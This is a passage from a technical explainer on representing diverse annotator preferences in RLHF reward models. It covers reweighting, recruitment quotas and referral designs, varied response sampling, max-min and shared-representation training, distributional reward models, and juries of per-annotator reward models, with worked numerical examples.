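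Equal treatment in this sense is different from representing the population. On the disputed prompts, let $q$ be the model's predicted probability that someone chooses the direct response. The average probability it gives to the chosen response is $0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$ for A and $0.3q + 0.7(1-q)$ for B. The two averages are equal only when $q=0.5$. If the constraint applied to these prompts alone, the reward model would have to score the two responses equally, even if A made up 90% of the population and the population therefore chose the direct response at a rate of 0.75. But Choi and colleagues average over many prompts, so the effect on a particular kind of prompt is hard to predict.

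They trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose social stereotypes. With this version of the penalty, the bias score of Google's Gemma 2 on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell only from 63.9% to 63.2%. Bias scores also fell for two other small models, from 11.9 to 9.2 and from 11.4 to 9.1.

The comparison was with the original language models, but a reward model trained on PRISM without the penalty would have been a better baseline, because some of the improvement could come from the PRISM data. BBQ measures stereotypes in answers, and these can decrease without the model's preferences moving closer to the population's.

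Choi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining unfairness, but one term in the bound shrinks only with the square root of the smallest group's size. Halving that term requires four times as many examples from that group, so the guarantee is weakest for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

### How far weights can move a score

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any set of label weights, if a reward model fits the weighted choice rates exactly, its score gap on every comparison must lie between the score gaps of the two most opposed annotators. This holds even if the developer uses different weights for each comparison.

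The proof is short. For a comparison $z$, let $d_{n,z}$ be annotator $n$'s own score gap and $\pi_{n,z}$ that person's share of the weight. The fitted gap $d_z$ satisfies

$$\sigma(d_z) = \sum_n \pi_{n,z}\,\sigma(d_{n,z}).$$

The right side is a weighted average, so it lies between the smallest and largest $\sigma(d_{n,z})$. Since $\sigma$ is increasing, the same holds for the gaps. Dividing the weight between the two most opposed annotators can produce any gap inside that range on that comparison.

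In the running example, A's members have a gap of 1.39 in favour of the direct response and B's have a gap of −0.85, so weights can produce any gap between these values. Ordinary post-stratification gives 0.20, but a developer who prefers to average people's scores could get 0.27, the average of the two groups' gaps, by giving A about 53% of the weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that weights chosen separately for each comparison can reproduce any weighted average of the annotators' preferences if scores are weighted sums of fixed features. To choose these weights, the developer first has to know those preferences, and most datasets have too few labels per person to estimate them well.

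Reweighting can sometimes produce the correct rate even when post-stratification fails. In the example where B's members in the pool choose the direct response half the time, giving them five sixths of the weight would produce the correct rate of 0.55. If they chose it 60% of the time, no weights could bring the rate below 0.60. Even when suitable weights exist, a developer would need outside evidence, such as the random benchmark, to find them. Those weights could also distort the results on other prompts, where the same people may be typical of B.

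Multilevel regression and Heckman's model can give estimates outside this range because they predict the choices of people who aren't in the pool. Those predictions depend on the model's assumptions, and the labels can't confirm them. Weights alone can't account for people missing from the pool. If everyone in the pool belongs to A and chooses the direct response 80% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of 1.39 whatever the weights are.

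## Recruiting a wider pool and keeping its disagreements

A developer whose pool has no members of group B has to recruit some, show them responses that differ in ways they care about, and train the model without averaging their choices with everyone else's.

### Quotas and random invitations

A quota fixes how many annotators to accept from each group. In the running example, 20 annotators from A and 20 from B give an expected rate of 0.55 without weights, if both groups do the same amount of labelling.

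Quotas also reduce sampling error. If each person in a simple random sample gives one label, the variance of a label is $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$. Under a quota, only the variation within groups matters:

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.185.$$

A quota sample of 100 people is therefore about as informative as a random sample of 134. The gain is larger when each person gives many labels. Forty randomly drawn annotators can never provide more information than about 160 independent labels on the disputed prompts, because the number who belong to A varies by chance. A quota removes that limit in this example, but only because everyone in a group is assumed to have the same choice rate. Real annotators vary a lot within any group a developer can record, so a quota would probably raise the limit only modestly.

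Quotas share a problem with post-stratification: the members of B who join may choose differently from the rest of B. Random invitations reduce this problem because they don't depend on recorded traits. A developer can combine the two methods by inviting people at random within each group. If 40% of A's members accept and 20% of B's do, getting 200 people from each takes 500 invitations to A and 1,000 to B. B's low acceptance rate also suggests that the members who accept may be unusual.

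Filling quotas on several traits at once is hard. The Community Alignment dataset has 3,603 annotators, but only 2,215 of them are in the subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Recruiting more people is also expensive. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, these annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. If each new annotator needed an hour of training, training 1,000 more would cost $28,000 to $90,000.

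### Seeds and referral limits

A company that recruits by referral can change who starts the chains and how many people each participant may refer. In the earlier example with one A seed and 31 people, limiting each person to one referral instead of two reduces A's expected share from 75.5% to 58%. This lowers the rate at which annotators choose the direct response from 0.68 to 0.59. After training from an evenly split base model at an optimisation strength of 5, the policy gives the direct response 86% of the time instead of 98%. Training on labels from the whole population would give 73%.

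Thirty rounds of referral take much longer than four, and if each participant has a 90% chance of finding a recruit, only 4% of chains would last all thirty. Starting with seeds from both groups is quicker. The table compares several designs under two assumptions about how people refer. In the middle column, they refer within their own group 90% of the time. In the last column, everyone's contacts are evenly split between the groups, but everyone is twice as likely to refer a given contact from A as one from the other group.

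| Design | A's expected share with homophily | A's expected share when everyone favours A |
|---|---|---|
| One A seed, two referrals each (31 people) | 75.5% | 68% |
| One A seed, one referral each (31 people) | 58% | 68% |
| One seed from each group, two referrals each (30 people) | 50% | 66% |
| Five seeds from each group, two referrals each (30 people) | 50% | 61% |

With homophily, a tree that starts in A leans towards A as much as a tree that starts in B leans towards B, so the two cancel out. When everyone prefers to recruit from A, both trees lean towards A. Adding seeds then helps only because seeds make up a larger share of the pool. Crawford and colleagues make the same distinction for health surveys. Researchers can often reduce the effects of homophily by choosing diverse seeds, but participants control whom they prefer to recruit. A labelling company could set quotas for referred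 recruits too, or it could pick at random from several eligible people listed by each referrer.

Balancing the seeds also requires the developer to know which groups matter. A referral limit weakens the seeds' influence on any trait that clusters among contacts, including traits nobody recorded.

A health survey in Winnipeg, Canada, tested two ways of finding seeds at the same time. Wylie and Jolly (2013), in *Understanding recruitment*, describe how a research nurse chose 22 seeds from groups at risk of HIV and other infections. Within days, other people who had heard about the study began phoning to ask if they could take part. The researchers accepted 118 of them as a second set of seeds, and gave everyone in both arms three coupons. The nurse's seeds led to 196 recruits and the callers to 264. The two arms produced different estimates for the same city, even after the standard correction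 for how many contacts people had:

| Estimated share of the population | Seeds chosen by the nurse | Seeds who phoned in |
|---|---|---|
| Solvent users | 30% | 43% |
| Street-involved youth | 16% | 5% |
| Men who have sex with men | 10% | 3% |
| Sex workers | 6% | 13% |

For these four groups, the two arms' confidence intervals overlapped only slightly or not at all. Intervals of this kind are usually too narrow, so the disagreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems.

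Wylie and Jolly attribute the differences to differential recruitment, because both sets of seeds included every group. For example, street-involved youth made up 16% of the callers but only 7% of the people recruited through the callers' chains. Their explanation is plausible, but the study can't rule out homophily combined with short chains. The longest chain had nine waves, and most were much shorter. Nobody knew the groups' true shares, so the study can't show which arm was more accurate.

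The callers are the group most relevant to annotator recruitment. They knew people in the study, but nobody had given them a coupon. Three quarters had left school early or were unsure of their schooling, compared with 57% of the nurse's recruits, and fewer had jobs. A labelling company that hires only through referrals could miss people like this, so it should also accept direct applications and record which route each person took.

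### Showing people responses that differ

A wide pool of annotators can't express its disagreements if the responses they compare are all alike. Suppose a language model answers disputed prompts cautiously 95% of the time and directly the other 5%, and developers sample two responses independently for each comparison. Only $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$ of the pairs contain one of each. Out of 10,000 labels on these prompts, about 950 record a choice between a direct and a cautious response, however many people gave them.

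Real models can be this one-sided. The Community Alignment researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, with four responses to each. One response was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a known division in values. They concentrated on secular versus traditional values, and on self-expression versus survival, which contrasts personal autonomy with economic and physical security. Every country had substantial numbers of people on each side of both divisions.

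The researchers then had 21 language models write their own answers and used GPT-4o to classify them. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expression region, which contained only 41% of people's scores. When a model produced four responses to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help.

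The survey probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models. People chose among prepared answers, while the models wrote their own. Each person also saw only a third of the prompts, so chance affected individual people's scores more than the models' averages. However, chance wouldn't explain why 21 models fell on the same side.

As a remedy, the researchers asked one model for all four responses at once and instructed it that they should "represent diverse values". They call this method negatively correlated sampling. Each response is generated with the earlier ones in context, so the model is less likely to repeat the same kind of answer. With this method, 60% of sets included a traditional response and 53% included one that expressed survival values.

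They also tested whether models could learn from these sets. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always favours one value, and labelled responses to the prompts from PRISM. When the responses were independent samples, fine-tuned models beat the original model only about half the time by that annotator's standard, even when the samples came from 21 different models. When the responses were varied sets from a single model, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. The gains from human labels would probably be smaller, because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, and an annotator with one fixed value is more consistent than a person.

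In the Community Alignment dataset, each conversation opened with three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary Llama response. Annotators made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least 10 people judged the same set of responses, so researchers can measure how their opinions divide.

Adding unusual responses for variety can also change how a pooled reward model ranks the ordinary ones, because a response's Borda count depends on the alternatives it is compared with.

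For *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three annotators examined 150 comparisons from six public datasets and classed 26 as paraphrases, or pairs of near-identical responses. A reward model's predictions correlated with estimated public preference about equally well for paraphrases (0.63) and other pairs (0.64), which hardly supports the paper's claim that reward models handle paraphrases badly. The correlation differed much more between prompts with several acceptable answers (0.57) and prompts with a single correct one (0.80). *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also reports that reward models' scores match human ratings less well where people disagree.

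### When disagreement looks like poor work

Widening a pool lowers agreement between annotators even if everyone works carefully. On the disputed prompts, two members of A make the same choice $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. Two people from the whole population agree only $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 50.5\%$ of the time. A manager who monitors the agreement rate could easily mistake this drop for carelessness among the new recruits.

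Removing people who often disagree with the majority would undo the wider recruitment. Members of A choose the majority's response on 80% of disputed prompts and members of B on 30%, so requiring 50% agreement on those prompts would exclude most of B. Statistical cleaning can have a similar effect. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 method as a way to infer a single correct label from several unreliable annotators. On disputed prompts, that method could treat B's tastes as errors.

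Quality checks should therefore use questions that don't depend on taste. Community Alignment trained all participants, gave them attention tests, and had people audit the explanations participants wrote for their choices.

### Training for the worst-off group

Adding new annotators may hardly change a single reward model, even if they label carefully. If members of B join an all-A pool and supply 10% of its labels, the pooled rate of choosing the direct response falls only from 0.80 to 0.75. When B supplies a share $b$ of the labels, the pooled rate differs from B's own rate by $0.5(1-b)$, so the fit is worst for the smallest groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a lower bound of the same form for the error in a group's reward model.

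They also measured the effect, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. A single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices when the groups were the same size. When the first group was ten times larger, the model predicted only 42%, worse than guessing.

Their alternative trains a separate reward model for each group and then a single policy for everyone:

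1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that person's labels.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' labels, and return to step 2 until the assignments stop changing.
4. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, update the policy to raise that group's reward, and repeat.

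The policy therefore aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \left\{\mathbb{E}[r_u(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})\right\},$$

where $r_u$ is group $u$'s reward model.

The method doesn't need demographic traits, but it needs annotator codes and enough labels from each person. In the simulation, it sorted all the users correctly by the fourth round. Real annotators would be harder to sort. Even a developer who knew A's and B's choice rates would put 25% of people in the wrong group after one label on a disputed prompt, about 16% after three, and 4% after ten. Spreading labels thinly over many people makes population estimates more precise but the groups harder to find.

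Chakraborty and colleagues tested the trained policies on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Across three pairs of groups, the max-min policy beat the original model 56 to 60% of the time by the second group's standards. A policy trained with a single reward model on ten-to-one data won 45 to 46% of the time, but the max-min policy appears to have been trained on groups of equal size. With equal groups, the single reward model's policy won 52 to 54% of the time, and 50 prompts are too few to establish that the max-min policy is better by 2 to 8 points.

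In a smaller experiment, most of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Max-min training produced reviews that were short and positive. This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both.

When tastes are directly opposed, the result depends on where each group's scale starts. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores doesn't change how well they fit the labels, but it can change which group counts as worst off. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy gives the direct response, and suppose that this probability is $1/2$ for the base model.

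- If rewards are relative to a coin toss, A gets $1.39(q-0.5)$ and B gets $-0.85(q-0.5)$. The best policy has $q = 50\%$.
- If each group's less favoured response scores 0, A gets $1.39q$ and B gets $0.85(1-q)$. The best policy has $q = 38\%$.
- If each group's favourite scores 0, the best policy has $q = 62\%$.

None of these answers depends on the sizes of the groups. This protects minorities, but it also gives a lot of power to any set of annotators treated as a group. Suppose groups A and B both prefer an accurate response, while 1% of annotators prefer an inaccurate one. If the developer treats that 1% as a separate group and measures rewards against a coin toss, the policy gives the inaccurate response half the time. If the developer counts them as members of A or B, the accurate response easily wins.

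Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a compromise that maximises average benefit while limiting how much any group can lose relative to a coin toss. In the A/B example, the average benefit rises with $q$. If B may lose at most 0.1, $q$ can reach $0.5 + 0.1/0.85 = 62\%$. If B may lose nothing, $q$ stays at 50%. Someone still has to choose the limit and the groups, but the choice is explicit.

Another objection to max-min training, raised in *MPO* (2025), is that it requires several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing objectives makes the training unstable.

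### Sharing data between groups

Separate reward models have too little data for the groups that pooling neglects. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment and found that the minority had to make up about 20% of the data before max-min training came close to treating both groups equally.

Their method writes group $u$'s score as

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^{\top} B\,w_u.$$

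Here $\phi$ is a list of features of the prompt and response, $B$ combines them into a few shared traits, and $w_u$ contains the group's weights on those traits. Everyone's labels help determine $B$, so with 1,000 features and 16 traits, a small group's labels have to determine only 16 weights instead of 1,000. Training then optimizes the policy for the worst-off group as before, with a deduction for rewards that the data leave uncertain.

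Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on simulated groups. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority mostly wanted positive ones but gave some weight to brevity. In the maths task, the majority mostly valued brevity and the minority mostly valued guiding questions, but both gave some weight to correct answers. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy that knew the true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

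| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped small groups most. On the maths task, it did worse once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because a group with enough labels is better served by its own reward model. The MaxMin maths score was also higher with 1% of the data than with 5%, which suggests that training runs vary by more than the reported margins of a few thousandths. The groups in both tasks were designed to share some tastes, which favours a method built to find shared traits.

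Max-min training may also protect a group other than the one its designers intend. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the worst-off group is the one whose own ideal policy would give the most varied responses. This is roughly the group with the weakest preferences, which need not be the smallest or most disadvantaged.

### Predicting a spread of preferences

Some reward models predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. In a common version, the model predicts a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$. If people's scores follow independent normal distributions, the probability of preferring response 1 is

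$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A nearly even split can mean that people find two responses equally good or that they strongly disagree, and preference labels alone don't show which. A 55% choice rate is consistent with mean rewards 0.18 apart and standard deviations of 1, but also with mean rewards 1.8 apart and standard deviations of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding two reference points, called anchors, to training.

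A normal distribution has only one peak, so it describes two opposed camps badly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model that can predict several peaks. On a dataset where several people had rated each response, the model predicted several peaks more often when the ratings diverged more. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts a probability for each score on an ordered scale, and treats a wide spread as a sign of low confidence. But a model's confidence may also be low on an unfamiliar prompt where people would all agree, so a wide spread doesn't necessarily indicate disagreement.

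Developers still have to decide what the policy should maximise. Suppose all annotators give one response 5 points, while half of them give another response 9 and the other half give it 2. The second response has a higher average, 5.5, but half the annotators strongly dislike it.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement with a small set of reward models. Each model has a weight, and the total weight of the models that prefer a response should match the share of annotators who prefer it. On a prompt that divides people 55 to 45, models with 55% of the weight should rank the direct response first. The procedure is as follows:

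1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who chose each response.
2. Subtract the set's current weighted vote from the observed share for each comparison.
3. Train another reward model on what remains, add it to the set, and recalculate all the weights.
4. Repeat until the error on held-out data stops falling.

A developer can then train a policy for each reward model and, for each request, pick a policy at random according to its weight. Even under strong optimisation, users would get the direct response about 55% of the time, because no single majority decides every answer. The developer can also show users several answers or let them choose a policy.

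On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models often matched the observed shares better than any single model that always predicts the majority choice could. This baseline is weak, because an ordinary reward model also predicts choice rates and could predict 55% for this prompt. The set's main advantage is that each member gives a consistent ranking that can be used to train a policy.

This approach needs no annotator codes or predefined groups. Halpern and colleagues object to predefined groups because small ones have too little data and people with the same recorded traits can still disagree sharply. But without codes, the members of the set may not match real people's views. If 55% choose direct answers about medicine and 55% choose them about law, the shares don't show whether these are the same people.

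The method also needs several labels for each comparison. Padmakumar and colleagues consider it too expensive to collect these for existing datasets, so they ask a language model for 10 votes on each pair instead. They then train their reward model to produce a larger score gap when the votes are unanimous than when they are split. On prompts with several acceptable answers, this raised the correlation with estimated public preference from 0.57 to 0.63. Those estimates were three annotators' guesses about how 10 people would split, so the improvement may not hold for real votes. Ten votes from one language model can't add the views of people missing from the pool.

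### Juries of personal reward models

Developers can also keep people's preferences separate until the model has to choose a response. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a jury of reward models, each of which represents one annotator:

1. Use everyone's labels to learn a few shared reward functions, and give each annotator a personal set of weights on them.
2. For each request, have the language model write several different responses.
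3. Draw a jury of annotators. Each juror's reward model ranks the responses, and a voting rule picks the winner.
4. As opinions change, collect a few labels from new annotators and fit only their weights.

The last step takes little work because the shared functions stay fixed. Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with invented weights on six moral values such as care, loyalty and purity. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted models ordered 86 to 91% of response pairs correctly. The test was favourable because the simulation gave the method the correct shared functions, so it did not have to learn them.

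Freedman then drew 200 juries of 30 people for each setting, compared four voting rules, and found that the rule matters more when the pool is wider. Juries from a single century usually picked the same response under every rule. On a question about gender equality, juries that mixed all three centuries most often chose the 16th century's favourite under plurality voting (the option with the most first-place votes wins) and instant runoff (eliminating the weakest option in rounds). Under Borda count and Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head victories, they most often chose the 20th century's favourite.

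The outcome also depends on which jurors are drawn. Under each rule, the usual winner on that question lost in a third or more of the juries. Suppose 60% of a population ranks the direct response first and everyone else ranks the cautious one first. About 10% of random 30-person juries would have a cautious majority. A developer who wants consistent answers could include every annotator's reward model in the vote, since each adds little computation. One who wants minorities to prevail occasionally might prefer to draw a new jury each time. People could also elect jurors, but an elected jury wouldn't necessarily mirror the population.

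To keep the jury current, Freedman suggests using only annotators from the last $\omega$ rounds of recruitment. If the population's preferences move by at most $\delta$ between rounds, the distance between the jury's preferences and the population's is at most

$$\text{fitting error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

A longer window includes more jurors, which generally reduces sampling error, but it also keeps older opinions. Freedman's estimate of how quickly sampling error shrinks assumes that each round's recruits are drawn at random from the population at that time. If a company recruits through referrals, the jury could instead follow the changing opinions of its annotators' acquaintances.
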